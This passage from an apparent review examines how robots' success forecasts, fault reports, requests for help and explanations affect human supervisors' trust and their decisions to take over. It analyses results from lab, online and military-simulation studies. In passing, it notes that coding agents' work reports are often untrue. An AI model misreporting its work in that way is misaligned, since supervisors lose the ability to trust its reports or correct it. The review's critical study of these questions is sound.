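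Conlon, Ahmed and Szafir (2024), in *Event-triggered robot self-assessment to aid in autonomy adjustment*, then used the method on a four-wheeled robot in a laboratory. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement between predictions and observations averaged 0.91 when the robot knew about sandbags in its path, 0.60 when the sandbags were unexpected, and 0.26 when a cardboard box blocked the way. The method therefore also detected surprises in the physical world, although less sharply than in simulation.

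The researchers tested the updated forecasts in simulation. The accuracy of these forecasts is harder to judge, because they compared them with forecasts that the robot recomputed at every step, not with how often it reached its goal. A more sensitive threshold brought the two sets of forecasts closer together but required more computing. Checking for a surprise took about three thousandths of a second, while a new forecast took about 46 seconds. That delay may be acceptable for a robot that can stop and wait, but the drivers in the fog experiment had only seven seconds to take over.

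The 2024 paper also describes ten demonstrations with a human supervisor. Each time, a box appeared in front of the robot, the robot stopped, and its forecast fell to "very bad". After the supervisor drove it around the box and returned control, the forecast rose to "very good" and the robot finished alone. The supervisor was Conlon, the paper's first author, who knew how the system worked. The demonstrations therefore show that the equipment lets a person take over and return control, but they are no evidence of how other people would use it. Israelsen and colleagues nevertheless list this work among their studies of human participants and say its findings were similar to those of the online experiments.

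The decision to take over was also easy. The robot had stopped in front of a box it couldn't pass, so its position alone showed that it needed help. A harder test would include surprises that look serious but do little harm, and damage that a supervisor can't see on camera.

### Beyond short online tasks

The online experiments left several parts of a supervisor's job untested. Participants risked losing a few bonus points rather than wrecking a robot, and people may follow a forecast more readily when little depends on it. They supervised only one robot and had no other tasks. The sessions lasted a few minutes, which was too short for participants to learn how the robot's forecasts tended to err or to grow tired of checking them.

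They were also untrained, which could matter a lot. *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention* (2026) compared novices, intermediates and experts supervising an exploring robot. Novices were about as confident in their interventions as experts, while intermediates were much less confident. Yet the novices' interventions were worse than those of experienced participants, and in some scenarios worse than leaving the robot alone. The comparison is rough because only 19 people, seven of them novices, gave confidence ratings. Still, it suggests that a forecast of likely failure, even a correct one, could prompt an untrained person to take over and make things worse.

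Researchers have begun to use more realistic settings. *Evaluating a Competency-Aware Robot for an Autonomous Exploration Mission*, a project page, describes a study in which 21 people used a real ground robot to explore an area. The robot forecast its success beforehand and updated the forecast along the way. The researchers wanted to know whether this helped people divide their attention between the robot and other tasks, but the page gives no results.

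The same research group continued its work at the Mars Desert Research Station, where crews rehearse life on Mars. In 2024, a crew of six spent two weeks there with a 30-pound, four-wheeled robot, according to the University of Colorado Boulder (2024). The mission commander, Sawicki, also co-wrote the resulting study, *Competency-Aware Collaborative Robotic Surface Exploration* (2025). Living and working with a robot for two weeks is far closer to a supervisor's job than eight drives on a website, but a crew of six is too small to show how most operators would behave.

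An experiment could follow trained operators for weeks as they work with a robot whose forecasts are sometimes wrong, to see whether they learn when to ignore a forecast. To find forecasts that were too pessimistic, the experimenters would need to let the robot finish some tasks even when it forecast a poor result, or rerun those tasks in simulation.

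## Reports of unexpected inputs and faults

A fault report can show the supervisor what to check or repair, provided the robot can detect the problem, whereas a success forecast gives one number or grade for a whole task.

### How a robot notices a fault

One way to detect faults is to check the assumptions behind a robot's decision-making algorithms, such as that an object is within reach. In assumption-alignment tracking, engineers list these assumptions and write a checker for each one, a program that turns sensor data into a yes, a no or a score. They then run the robot many times and train a statistical model to predict success from the checkers' results. Cao, Crandall and Goodrich use this method in *Generating Explanations for Autonomous Robots using Assumption-Alignment Tracking* to report which assumptions are false, how likely the robot is to succeed, and how likely it would be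 to succeed if a particular assumption were true. To estimate the last figure, the software changes that assumption's checker result and runs the model again.

Cao and colleagues demonstrated the method on a simulated robot that arranges nine blocks on a table. Early in one run, the robot reported a 5% chance of success, or 75% if an assumption labelled "setup grippable" were true. When that assumption became true a few steps later, the forecast rose to about 75%. The forecasts had an AUROC of 0.92 and a calibration error of 8.6 percentage points, though the test data came from only 19 runs. A supervisor could use the forecasts for different assumptions to decide which problem to fix first. But few people other than the robot's designers would know what "setup grippable" means, and the reports weren't tested on users.

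Israelsen and colleagues point out that engineers can rarely list every assumption. The robot gives no warning when an assumption missing from the list is false. They also point out that a false assumption doesn't necessarily mean the task will fail. The block-arranging robot still had a 75% chance of success while another of its assumptions was false.

A robot can also compare its recent results with its past experience. In *Toward Competent Robot Apprentices* (Thierauf, Law and colleagues, 2024), a robot keeps separate records of how often each action succeeds when the robot is fully working, when its motors have no power and when its gripper is jammed. It compares the results of its last few actions with each record and switches to the one that fits best. In one demonstration, the researchers jammed the gripper with a piece of plastic. When the gripper failed to close, the robot switched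 to the jammed-gripper record, and its forecast chance of grabbing the top of a gearbox fell from 99% to zero, although it hadn't tried to grab one since the jam.

This method doesn't need a list of assumptions, but the robot detects a problem only after something goes wrong. After the researchers cut the power to its motors, the robot still forecast a 100% chance of driving to the next object. Its forecasts fell to zero only after it had failed to carry out further commands. The method also needs a stored record that resembles the new fault.

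A robot can detect its own errors from the reactions of people around it. *Robot Error Awareness Through Human Reactions* (2025) describes a system that monitors users' facial movements and speech for signs of an error. In a study with 28 people, it detected errors faster than a system that only reacted to them, and users viewed it more favourably. Such a system may help the robot recover, but it is a poor source of warnings for a supervisor, because the robot can only pick up a reaction once the supervisor has noticed something.

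### A notice, an apology or a repair

In experiments on how people respond to fault reports, researchers usually script the robot's messages, so the messages are true, unlike many work reports from coding agents.

Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal (2026), in *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)*, had 54 people each solve six puzzles with a one-armed robot. The robot placed four of the seven pieces in each puzzle, and it failed once in each of the second, fourth and sixth puzzles. Each time, it froze for 15 seconds while holding a piece, put a triangle where a parallelogram belonged, or failed to close its gripper and carried on as if it were holding something.

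The researchers also varied how the robot responded to a fault. With "no awareness", it carried on without comment. With "partial awareness", it told the participant that "something might have gone wrong with me", apologised, and invited the participant to fix anything that needed it. With "full awareness", it named the fault and apologised, and after a misplaced piece or a failed grasp it also corrected the error itself.

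Trust averaged 6.66 out of 7 after the faultless first puzzle and 5.69 after the first failure. After misplaced pieces and failed grasps, people trusted the robot more if it showed partial or full awareness of the failure than if it showed none. Trust didn't differ significantly between partial and full awareness. After a freeze, awareness made no significant difference to trust.

Full awareness combined a diagnosis, an apology and usually a repair, so its effect can't be credited to the fault report alone. Partial awareness included an apology and a request for help, but no repair. The freeze is the closest to a test of words alone, because the robot had nothing to repair. The words had no clear effect in that case. Tabatabaei and colleagues' statistical tests don't support the suggestion in their discussion that acknowledging a freeze lowered trust.

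The ratings also can't show whether people trusted the robot the right amount. The robot failed in three of the six puzzles whatever message it gave. A robot that corrects its own errors deserves more trust than one that doesn't, but the researchers had no measure of how much more. Participants took fixed turns with the robot, so they never had to decide whether to rely on it.

Participants' comments suggest a more practical benefit. One was "very lost and unsure whether to help or not" after a silent failure. Another saw the robot misplace a piece and suspected that they had misread the puzzle. People can learn from even a vague notice that the robot made the mistake and that they may need to step in.

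Thierauf and colleagues came closer to isolating the effect of the notice. They showed 20 people videos of a robot with a jammed gripper trying to pick up a tray. Average trust was 2.33 out of 7 when the robot failed silently and 2.73 when it then announced that it couldn't pick up the tray, but the difference was not significant. Trust was 3.82 when the robot added that its gripper was jammed. Two other versions of the robot detected in advance that they couldn't grasp the tray. Trust was 4.01 in the one that waited for a new instruction and then scooped the tray up, and 4.53 in the one that proposed scooping and did it unprompted.

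The first two videos differed only in the notice, though everyone saw the silent failure first. The study had 20 participants, so it could easily have missed a modest effect. The effect of the reason is more surprising, because participants had all watched a researcher fit the part that jammed the gripper and so already knew the cause of the fault. They learned from the reason only that the robot could diagnose itself.

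None of these experiments varied only whether a robot reported an unexpected sensor reading. The faults were all real, and people could usually see that something had gone wrong. A direct test would have two groups supervise the same robot with the same unexpected readings, some harmless and some followed by a failure, but would report the readings to only one group. If the reports improved people's judgement, that group would take over more often than the other group before failures, but not at other times.

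### Explaining what went wrong

When a robot stops, its supervisor needs to know what to do about it. Das, Banerjee and Chernova (*Explainable AI for Robot Failures*, 2021) tested which details help people without technical training. Seventy people watched a simulated robot fail to move objects from a dining table to a kitchen counter. They first diagnosed six failures without help, then 12 more with either no explanation or one of four kinds.

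The simplest explanation gave only the failed action (the robot could not find the object). Others added the cause (the object was hidden from view), the last action the robot had completed (it had finished scanning), or both. People's diagnoses improved most when the explanation included both. Explanations that gave the cause improved diagnoses significantly more than those that didn't. People also chose the right remedy more often with these explanations than with none. The full explanation was especially useful for internal faults, which people can't see in the scene.

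Das and colleagues didn't measure trust, but their results are more directly relevant to supervision than many trust ratings are. A person who can tell whether an object is hidden or missing knows whether to move whatever is blocking it or fetch the object.

A more detailed message can also mislead. In *Reactive or Proactive?*, LeMasurier, Gautam and colleagues (2024) showed 186 people videos of a robot that had to pick up a screw and put it in a caddy. An experimenter had emptied the screw bin, moved it, or put the caddy out of reach. One version of the robot announced only that it could not complete its task. Another named the step that had failed, for example that it could not pick up a screw because it could not detect one. A third used assumption checkers to name the problem before attempting the step that would fail.

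| | Bare notice | Failed step named | Problem named in advance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct cause chosen: bin empty | 24% | 38% | 63% |
| Correct cause chosen: bin moved | 59% | 57% | 73% |
| Correct cause chosen: caddy out of reach | 33% | 39% | 81% |
| Confidence in that choice (out of 7) | 5.21 | 5.72 | 6.00 |
| Trust in the robot (out of 7) | 3.66 | 4.08 | 4.47 |

When the bin was empty and the robot named the failed step, 52% of people wrongly concluded that there were screws in the bin but the robot couldn't detect them, compared with 5% of those who got a notice with no explanation. The explanation was true, since the robot had failed to detect a screw, but it would have led many people to inspect the camera when they should have refilled the bin.

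Trust was a poor measure of how well these messages helped people diagnose faults. Averaged over the three faults, naming the failed step raised correct diagnoses only from 39% to 45%, while naming the problem in advance raised them to 73%, yet each change raised trust by about 0.4 points. People's confidence was also a poor guide to their understanding. It averaged more than 5 out of 7 even after the bare notice, when most people chose the wrong cause.

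The best message was both earlier and more specific than the others, so the experiment can't show whether timing or specificity mattered more. It also had no condition in which the robot stayed silent, so it can't show what effect the bare notice had.

Robots can also describe their limits before anything goes wrong. Leite and co-authors (2025) had 120 people talk to a robot in a restaurant setting. People preferred the robot to explain its capabilities in advance, and they adjusted their behaviour. A general description of a robot's abilities may prevent some misunderstandings, but it can't reveal a new fault.

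### Robots that ask for help

A robot that predicts difficulty with a task can ask a person to take over. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024), college students supervised a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves. The robot succeeded in 97% of its attempts when its path to the object was clear and 75% when something obstructed it. It sometimes asked the student to collect the object by remote control, more often when the path was obstructed. Students could also take over without being asked.

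The team earned 3 points if the robot succeeded, 1 if it asked for help and 0 if the student took over unasked, and lost 4 if the robot failed. With these payoffs, letting the robot try is better on average than taking over unasked when its chance of success is above 57%. The robot's chances were well above that even on obstructed paths, so taking over unasked lowered the team's expected score unless the student could see a particular failure coming. Students still took over in 18% of the robot's attempts on obstructed paths.

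To explain these takeovers, the researchers fitted a model in which a student's trust is either high or low and is inferred from the student's actions. In the fitted model, students let the robot try obstructed paths 94% of the time when trust was high and 43% when it was low. A request for help on an obstructed path turned low trust into high trust with an estimated probability of 0.13. The paper suggests that asking may repair trust, but the standard error was 0.17, so the true effect could be zero. For a success on an obstructed path, the estimated probability was 0.64, with a standard error of 0.27.

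The researchers then programmed the robot to ask for help on obstructed paths only when the model's estimated probability of high trust was 73% or less. Among the 18 new participants with usable data, the median score was 84 with this policy and 69 with a robot that never asked, and trust ratings were also higher with the policy. But the experiment didn't include a robot that asked whenever the path was obstructed, so the gains may have come from asking at all rather than from taking trust into account.

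The policy also makes requests a less reliable guide to the robot's ability, though a supervisor would naturally take one as a sign that the robot is likely to fail. The robot asked partly because it estimated that the supervisor distrusted it, so at the same shelf it could make a request to one person and not to another. Asking for this reason may prevent needless takeovers.

Asking for help seems to reduce trust less than failing does. In Mangalindan and Srivastava (2024), *Assistance-Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, 11 students supervised a similar robot while using a mouse to follow a moving ball. On obstructed paths, they rated their trust at 7.36 on an 11-point scale after a success, 6.98 after a request for help and 6.68 after a failure. A request also let them finish with the ball before helping, because the robot stopped and waited. When the robot tried alone, they had to watch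 it while following the ball, in case they needed to stop it.

### Alarms that are often wrong

When faults are rare, most alarms can be false, as in the earlier example of a detector that was right 95% of the time. People who hear many false alarms tend to stop responding, but that isn't always a mistake. In that example, the supervisor's best policy was to ignore every alarm unless checking took little effort. A low response rate is a problem when people also ignore alarms that justify taking over, or stop making checks worth the effort.

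Alarm researchers distinguish "compliance", which means acting when an alarm sounds, from "reliance", which in this narrower sense means carrying on when none sounds. False alarms give people a reason to comply less, while missed faults give them a reason to rely less and check for themselves. A common assumption is that both changes happen because people lose trust in the system.

*Trust and the Compliance–Reliance Paradigm* reports that trust helped explain the link between false alarms and compliance, but the evidence favoured no such role in the link between missed faults and reliance. If so, a supervisor may watch the robot more closely after missed faults without reporting lower trust, and a trust questionnaire would not predict the change. The paper recommends updating training and design advice that assumes trust drives both compliance and reliance.

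One remedy is to state how likely an alarm is to be right, but there are several ways of doing so. Du, Huang and Yang (2019), in *Not all information is equal*, examined how different types of likelihood information affect trust, compliance, reliance and performance. The detector in the earlier example shows how far apart the figures can be:

| What the supervisor could be told | Figure |
|---|---|
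| Share of faults that set off an alarm | 95% |
| Share of fault-free tasks with no alarm | 95% |
| Share of alarms that are genuine | 16% |
| Share of silences that are correct | 99.95% |

A supervisor who hears an alarm needs the third figure, because they can compare it directly with the success rate they require. The first two are equally true, but the supervisor may take them to mean that an alarm is 95% likely to be genuine. To work out the third figure from the first two, the supervisor would have to know how common faults are and do arithmetic while the alarm is sounding. But the third figure is correct only while faults remain as common as before, so a dust storm could soon make it wrong.

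Another option is to grade alarms by strength. Suppose the same detector can split its 590 alarms per 10,000 tasks into 100 strong ones, 70 of them genuine, and 490 weak ones, 25 of them genuine. With the earlier payoffs, a supervisor who takes over only after strong alarms averages 9.8 points per task, compared with 9.6 for one who ignores every alarm and 9.5 for one who takes over after every alarm. The detector misses as many faults as before, but the supervisor can now tell which alarms to act on.

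### Restoring trust and setting it correctly

Many studies of robot failures are about how to win back lost trust, which is a different aim from calibrating it. Suppose a worn gripper lowers a robot's success rate at grasping from 95% to 60%. The robot drops something, and its supervisor's estimate of that rate falls from 95% to 50%. An apology then raises the estimate to 90%. In a study of trust repair, this would count as a success, but the estimate has gone from 10 points too low to 30 points too high. If the gripper were not worn and the robot had dropped the object only because someone bumped into it, its success rate would still be 95%, and the same apology would have brought the estimate closer to the truth.

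To help people trust a robot the right amount, a fault report should make clear whether the cause will last. A robot that reports a jammed gripper gives its supervisor reason to expect the next grasp to fail too. Yet this was the message that raised trust in the caddy experiment. Participants may have thought the robot was good at diagnosing its own faults, which would be a sensible reason to trust its next fault report but not to expect its next grasp to succeed.

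People can also regain confidence without any report. Violette, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability*, had 326 people watch videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a plastic bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants staked $2 on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence in the choice. The researchers combined the two answers into a score from −5 (very confident in the coin) to 5 (very confident in the robot). The first video showed a success, one of five failures, or one of those failures followed by a success:

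| What the first video showed | Change in score after failure only | Change in score after failure, then success |
|---|---|---|
| Robot pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 | +0.23 |
| Robot froze | −2.46 | +1.60 |
| Robot put a marker in a mug | −1.68 | +1.13 |
| Robot put a stapler in the trash | −0.67 | +0.61 |
| Robot put a reusable thermos in the trash | +0.19 | +1.93 |

A success with no failure before it raised the score by 1.31. Everyone then watched two more successes, and 95% then bet on the robot with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. The robot never apologised or explained anything. People who had seen only a failure in the first video still ended with a lower average score than the rest (3.88 versus 4.58).

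Bets are better evidence than trust ratings, because participants had money at stake and the outcome showed whether they had chosen well. The shift back towards the robot was also reasonable. Someone who initially considered every success rate equally likely should estimate the robot's chance of success at one in three after one failure and three in five after two further successes, so they should bet on the coin first and the robot later. But the score isn't a probability, so it can't be used to check whether people's confidence was right.

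Participants' reactions to the different failures are harder to justify. All five robots failed at the same task, but people lost much more confidence in the one that couldn't grip the bottle than in the one that threw away a thermos. The evidence that the type of failure affected confidence is fairly weak, because the result narrowly missed the researchers' significance threshold after they corrected for multiple tests. Some people may have assumed that a wrong choice of object is easier to correct than a poor grip.

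Of the people who saw the robot throw away the thermos instead of the bottle, 42% thought it had done the job, although the bottle was still on the table. A fault report would have helped them, but a robot that mistook a thermos for a bottle would be unlikely to produce one, because checks that it had gripped an object and dropped it in the trash would both have passed.

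## Explanations from robots and vehicles

A fault report describes something that has already gone wrong, but a robot can also explain its advice before anyone knows whether the advice is right, to help the supervisor decide whether to follow it. Most experiments on such explanations use military simulations. In interpreting their results, it matters whether people rejected more wrong advice or just accepted more advice of every kind. It also matters whether the explanation included a statement of uncertainty, because that is a success forecast and might have had the same effect without any reasons.

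### A scouting robot

In *The Impact of POMDP-Generated Explanations on Trust and Performance in Human-Robot Teams* (Wang, Pynadath and Hill, 2016), people searched a simulated town with a robot scout. The robot scanned each of eight buildings with a weapons sensor, a camera and a microphone, then reported whether the building was safe. The participant then chose whether to wear protective gear inside, which took about 30 seconds to put on and another 30 to take off. If the participant entered a dangerous building without the gear, they died in the simulation and the team had to restart the town.

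Each participant did three missions with the same robot. One version of the robot was always right. The other had a faulty camera that missed gunmen, so about one in six of its reports was wrong, and each time it reported a dangerous building as safe.

The robot made its decisions with a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a method that assigns probabilities to things the robot can't observe directly and picks the action with the best expected result. Wang and colleagues wrote templates that turn parts of this calculation into sentences, and compared four kinds of message:

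| Template | Typical content |
|---|---|
| No explanation | The café is safe |
| Confidence level | The café is safe, with 78% confidence |
| Two sensor readings | The café is safe; the weapons sensor found nothing and the camera saw no gunmen |
| Three sensor readings | As above, and the microphone picked up a friendly conversation |

With the faulty robot, the results were:

| | No explanation | Two readings | Three readings | Confidence level |
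|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 4.31 | 4.28 | 6.07 | 6.15 |
| Missions completed successfully | 52% | 43% | 94% | 97% |
| Correct decisions | 72% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 74% | 77% | 82% | 85% |
| Right advice accepted (estimate) | 78% | 81% | 91% | 96% |
| Wrong advice accepted (estimate) | 57% | 59% | 34% | 28% |

The last two rows follow from the two above if one report in six was wrong, but the paper does not include them. They are approximate because each death restarted the search and changed the mix of buildings. They suggest that the confidence level and the three readings both helped people accept right advice and reject wrong advice, whereas a general rise in trust would have increased acceptance of wrong advice too.

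Showing people the two readings made almost no difference. The broken camera reported no gunmen whether or not any were there, so its reading couldn't show which reports were wrong. The microphone's reading could reveal errors because it sometimes picked up a suspicious conversation in a building where the camera had detected nobody. The confidence level gave no reason for the advice, but it fell when the sensors' readings conflicted, and it worked about as well as the three readings. Both messages may therefore have helped by conveying uncertainty, one as a number and the other through readings that let people infer it.

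No template made a significant difference to trust, decisions or mission success when the robot was always right. That robot gave no wrong advice to reject, and people without an explanation already followed 93% of its advice.

The comparison has two weaknesses. The researchers first compared only the two-reading message with no explanation, then recruited people for the other two messages in a second round. Also, all the participants who gave incomplete data were in groups that received explanations. In *Trust Calibration within a Human-Robot Team*, Wang, Pynadath and Hill analysed only 37 of the 50 people the design assigned to the faulty robot and one of the two successful messages. If people whose missions were going badly were more likely to quit, these messages would look better than they were. The second paper has 160 recruits, the same number as the corresponding groups of the larger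 study, and almost identical averages, so it isn't a replication.

### The same robot with military students

A later experiment avoided both problems by having each person work with and without explanations. Wang, Pynadath and colleagues, in *Is It My Looks?*, recruited 61 students at a US military school for eight missions of 15 buildings each. The robot was wrong about three buildings in every mission. It stated its confidence in half the missions and gave no explanation in the rest.

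| | No explanation | Confidence level |
|---|---|---|
| Trust in the robot's ability (out of 7) | 2.99 | 5.07 |
| Decisions that followed the robot | 89% | 79% |
| Correct decisions | 69% | 85% |
| Right advice accepted (estimate) | 86% | 90% |
| Wrong advice accepted (estimate) | nearly all | 35% |
| Students who identified the faulty part | 41% | 28% |

Wang and colleagues point out that when the robot gave its confidence level, students followed it about as often as it was right (80%). That match alone is weak evidence of calibration. The fall in accepted errors is much stronger evidence, because students didn't also reject more correct advice.

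Trust scores on the questionnaire rose by two points, while reliance fell by ten percentage points. Anyone who saw only the questionnaire would probably have expected reliance to rise. The students may have trusted the robot more because its confidence level made it more useful.

After each mission, students had to say which parts of the robot needed repair. When the robot stated its confidence, they felt that they understood it better but identified the faulty part less often. Wang and colleagues suggest that students who didn't see the confidence level had to work out from experience what was wrong with the robot. The confidence level improved decisions about individual buildings but may have discouraged students from learning how the robot worked. The sensor readings might have prevented this, but the experiment didn't include them.

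Having the robot admit its mistakes and promise to learn from them made no significant difference to participants' trust or decisions. Participants trusted a dog-shaped robot less than a wheeled one after the first mission, but there was no difference from the second mission on.

These experiments show what people can do with an informative confidence level. The simulated robot had an accurate model of how its sensors related to the danger, and its confidence fell when the sensors conflicted. The confidence that language-model agents stated in the programming tests was much less informative, so it would have helped these students much less.

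### Plans, reasons and projected outcomes

The Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model, which Chen and colleagues proposed in 2014, sorts what an agent might show its operator into three levels. It draws on a theory by the engineer Mica Endsley, in which people first perceive the elements of a situation, then understand them, then project what will happen next. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, a review for Australia's defence department, describes the levels:

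| Level | What the agent shows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Its goals, current state and proposed actions | Send a boat to search this sector |
| 2 | Its reasons and the constraints it considered | The boat is fast and has suitable sensors |
| 3 | Projected outcomes, chances of success and uncertainty | Fog may slow the boat, but it is unclear by how much |

Chen and colleagues suggest that in an emergency, an operator may need only the proposed action and its projected outcome, not all three levels. Level 2 corresponds to an explanation and Level 3 largely to a success forecast. Experiments based on the model usually add each level to the ones below it, so they can show the effect of adding uncertainty to reasons but not the effect of giving uncertainty without reasons.

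*Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (Mercado, Rupp and colleagues, 2016) tested the model with operators who directed several unmanned vehicles. For each mission, an agent recommended one plan and offered a second as a backup. Each operator did eight missions at each level of transparency. In three of the eight, the recommended plan was wrong because of outside information, such as an intelligence report or the commander's intent.

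Participants accepted the agent's correct recommendations about 76% of the time when they saw only the plan, 87% when they also saw the reasons, and 89% when they saw the uncertainty too. They also rejected more of its wrong recommendations when they saw the reasons, with or without the uncertainty. Showing more information did not increase response time or workload.

Participants improved both at accepting correct recommendations and at rejecting wrong ones, so the explanations did more than encourage acceptance. Most of the gain in correct acceptances came before uncertainty information was added, so the reasons had an effect of their own. They may have helped participants see which facts the agent had left out, since someone who had just read an intelligence report could compare it with the factors in the agent's display. Each person's rejection rate is a rough measure, though, because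 there were only three wrong recommendations per level.

Stowers and colleagues then separated projected outcomes from uncertainty in a similar task. Each statement of uncertainty gave an assumption the agent had made about something unknown, for example that a search of unknown length would be quick. Adding these statements improved performance, most clearly in rejecting wrong recommendations. An operator who knows that the search will be slow can see from such a statement why the plan might fail, which a percentage wouldn't show.

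More information doesn't always help people judge an agent's suggestions. Bhaskara describes an experiment by Wright and colleagues in which an agent suggested new routes for a convoy. Giving a short reason, such as dense fog, only marginally increased how often operators correctly accepted or rejected the suggestions. Adding how long ago the agent had received the report didn't increase this further and seemed to create ambiguity, since an old fog report might mean that the fog had cleared or that it had spread.

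Trust ratings give mixed evidence on whether showing an agent's uncertainty helps. Bhaskara reports that trust in Mercado and colleagues' agent rose only when the display included uncertainty. *Effects Of Agent Transparency On Human-Autonomy Teaming Effectiveness* (2017) reports two studies in which trust rose with transparency, but adding uncertainty didn't raise it further.

### Reasons and confidence tested separately

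*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* (Tatasciore, Strickland and Loft, 2024) varied reasons and confidence independently. In Australia, 131 students each completed 200 simulated missions in which they chose between two uncrewed vehicles. The better choice depended on travel time, fuel use, how easily others could detect the vehicle, and conditions such as rain along its route. A program recommended one vehicle and was right 75% of the time. Students had 25 seconds to accept the recommendation or choose the other vehicle, and then found out whether the program had been right.

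In half the missions, students saw only how much weight the program gave each factor. In the other half, they also saw its calculation, in bar graphs with symbols for the conditions it had included. The program's wrong recommendations came from missing a condition or miscalculating its effect, so students could find the error by comparing the graphs with the map.

About half the students also saw whether the program was "highly" or "somewhat" confident. They learned in training that these labels meant 90% and 60%, and both figures were accurate.

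| | Weights only | Full calculation |
|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted, no confidence label | 85% | 91% |
| Right advice accepted, with confidence label | 87% | 91% |
| Wrong advice rejected, no confidence label | 72% | 73% |
| Wrong advice rejected, with confidence label | 72% | 73% |

The full calculation helped students accept right advice but not reject wrong advice. It also made their correct decisions about a second faster on average, lowered their workload and raised their trust. Students leaned more towards agreeing with the program, so Tatasciore and colleagues warn that transparency may lead people to over-rely on incorrect advice. In this experiment, however, students didn't accept more wrong advice, which they would have done if they had simply become more agreeable. They got better at telling right advice from wrong, but only because they rejected right advice less often.

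Students who later saw no confidence label chose the better vehicle in 84% of practice missions, which they did without advice. The published rates imply that, with advice, they chose correctly in about 82% of missions when shown only the weights and 86.5% when shown the full calculation. Advice without its calculation may not have helped them at all, although the practice missions came first and were few.

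Students still accepted more than a quarter of the wrong recommendations when the error was on the screen. Perhaps a missing graph symbol is easy to overlook, while a complete and correct graph quickly reassures someone who already leans towards the recommended vehicle. An explanation that people can use to verify an answer does not always help, because they also have to carry out the check, and some errors are harder to spot than others.

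Students paid attention to the confidence label, but it had no overall effect. When the label was "highly" confident, they accepted 91% of the program's right advice but rejected only 64% of its wrong advice. When it was "somewhat" confident, they accepted 87% of the right advice and rejected 74% of the wrong advice, so the gain in rejecting wrong advice offset the loss in accepting right advice.

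Tatasciore and colleagues contrast this with the icing experiment, in which pilots did benefit from knowing an aid's confidence. That aid was right 89% of the time when its confidence was high and 25% when it was low, so pilots could do well by rejecting low-confidence advice. In the vehicle task, even "somewhat confident" advice was right more often than not, so a student with no other information would have done best to accept the advice whatever its label. Students also had plenty of other information to use. The scouting robot's confidence level was more useful because participants had no other way to judge a building before going in.

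People may also use an explanation more carefully when they expect errors. Before each block of missions, Gegoff and colleagues (2023) told people how reliable a similar program was. Tatasciore and colleagues report that higher transparency in that experiment helped people reject wrong advice from the less reliable program but not from the more reliable one. The participants may have stopped checking a program they expected to be right. That would be a reasonable way to save effort, but it would make them more likely to miss rare errors.

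Other results are less favourable. In a 2021 experiment by Bhaskara and colleagues, people with a more transparent display rejected wrong advice less often and were worse at telling right advice from wrong. Reviews generally find that transparency improves accuracy, but a display that gives reasons can also increase over-reliance.

One possible remedy is to monitor people's trust and tell them when it is inappropriate. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) tested this in another vehicle-management task. When their trust didn't fit the program's performance, participants got a message to take their time and check the display carefully. A more transparent display again improved accuracy, speed, workload and trust, but the feedback didn't improve accuracy with either display.

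The message's failure fits the pattern of the other experiments. The message gave general advice on how to behave, but no new information about whether the current recommendation was right. It might still help people who have stopped checking recommendations, as operators sometimes do on long shifts. The participants had to accept or reject every recommendation, so they had little chance to become that inattentive.

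### When a robot leaves the planned route

A robot may also need to explain an action its human partner didn't expect. In *The Journey or the Destination* (Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues, 2024), 82 people followed a four-legged robot through a simulated military mission to collect supplies from a helicopter. In training, the robot led them across a bridge. The experimenters stressed that the team must keep to this route because it had been coordinated with the pilot. During the mission itself, the robot turned off towards the riverbed.

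For half the participants, the robot was silent throughout. For the others, it announced its movements and explained that it was turning because it had found a faster route now that the river had dried up. Participants couldn't see the river at that point. The shortcut then either saved two minutes or led to quicksand, and the mission failed.

Trust fell after the unexplained turn but stayed stable after the explained one, leaving a gap of 1.2 points on a seven-point scale. By the end, people whose shortcut had succeeded trusted the robot 1.6 points more than those whose shortcut had failed. The explanation's effect didn't depend on the outcome. Even when the riverbed proved impassable, people who had heard the false reason trusted the robot more than people who had heard nothing. The explanation didn't increase workload or distract participants from counting barrels.

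Kox and colleagues conclude that the explanation prevented an unjustified loss of trust. That holds for the shortcut that worked, but the robot gave the same reason before the one that failed, so the explanation couldn't have helped anyone tell a good shortcut from a bad one. It raised trust equally in both cases and so didn't improve resolution. The robot expressed no uncertainty. If it had also stated how sure it was about the riverbed, people might have had some basis for telling the two shortcuts apart.

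The experiment also can't show whether the explanation changed reliance, because participants had to stay close to the robot and couldn't refuse the detour or return to the bridge. Some of the effect may have come from the announcement of the turn rather than the explanation, since the talking robot gave both. A general preference for a talking robot is a less likely cause, because the regular announcements alone had no effect on trust in training, when the robot kept to the plan.

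### Cars that explain their driving

Passengers and drivers face a similar problem when an automated car brakes or steers without warning. *Why did my car just do that?* (Koo et al., 2015) tested spoken messages in a driving simulator with automatic braking. Just before the car braked, it announced its action ("The car is braking"), the reason ("Obstacle ahead"), both, or neither.

Drivers who heard only the car's action drove poorly. Drivers preferred hearing only the reason for the action, and drove better with it. Those who heard both drove most safely but had more negative feelings. None of the messages expressed uncertainty.

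This result is about how people drive alongside the automation. The car braked whatever the driver thought of the reason, so the experiment doesn't show whether an explanation would help drivers judge the automation's advice or override unnecessary braking. "Obstacle ahead" is also a hazard warning, so it would help even a driver who had never wondered why the car was braking.

Kox and colleagues cite an automated-driving study in which explanations increased trust more when they came before the car acted than after. An early explanation gives a driver time to look at the road and respond, but it can be wrong.

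Kaufman and colleagues (2024) tested wrong explanations in *What Did My Car Say?*, a simulated driving study with 232 people. Errors made people less comfortable relying on the car and less satisfied with the explanations. Errors also lowered people's ratings of the car's driving ability, although the car drove identically whether the explanations were right or wrong.

Whether that loss of trust was a mistake depends on how the car produces its explanations. If the same software identifies obstacles and explains the braking, a car that reports a pedestrian where there is only a signpost has probably misidentified the signpost, and its passenger has good reason to worry about the next junction. But if a separate language model writes the explanations after the event, the error may be unrelated to the driving. A passenger who hears only the explanation can't tell which of these systems produced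 it.

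## Confidence and explanations in AI advice

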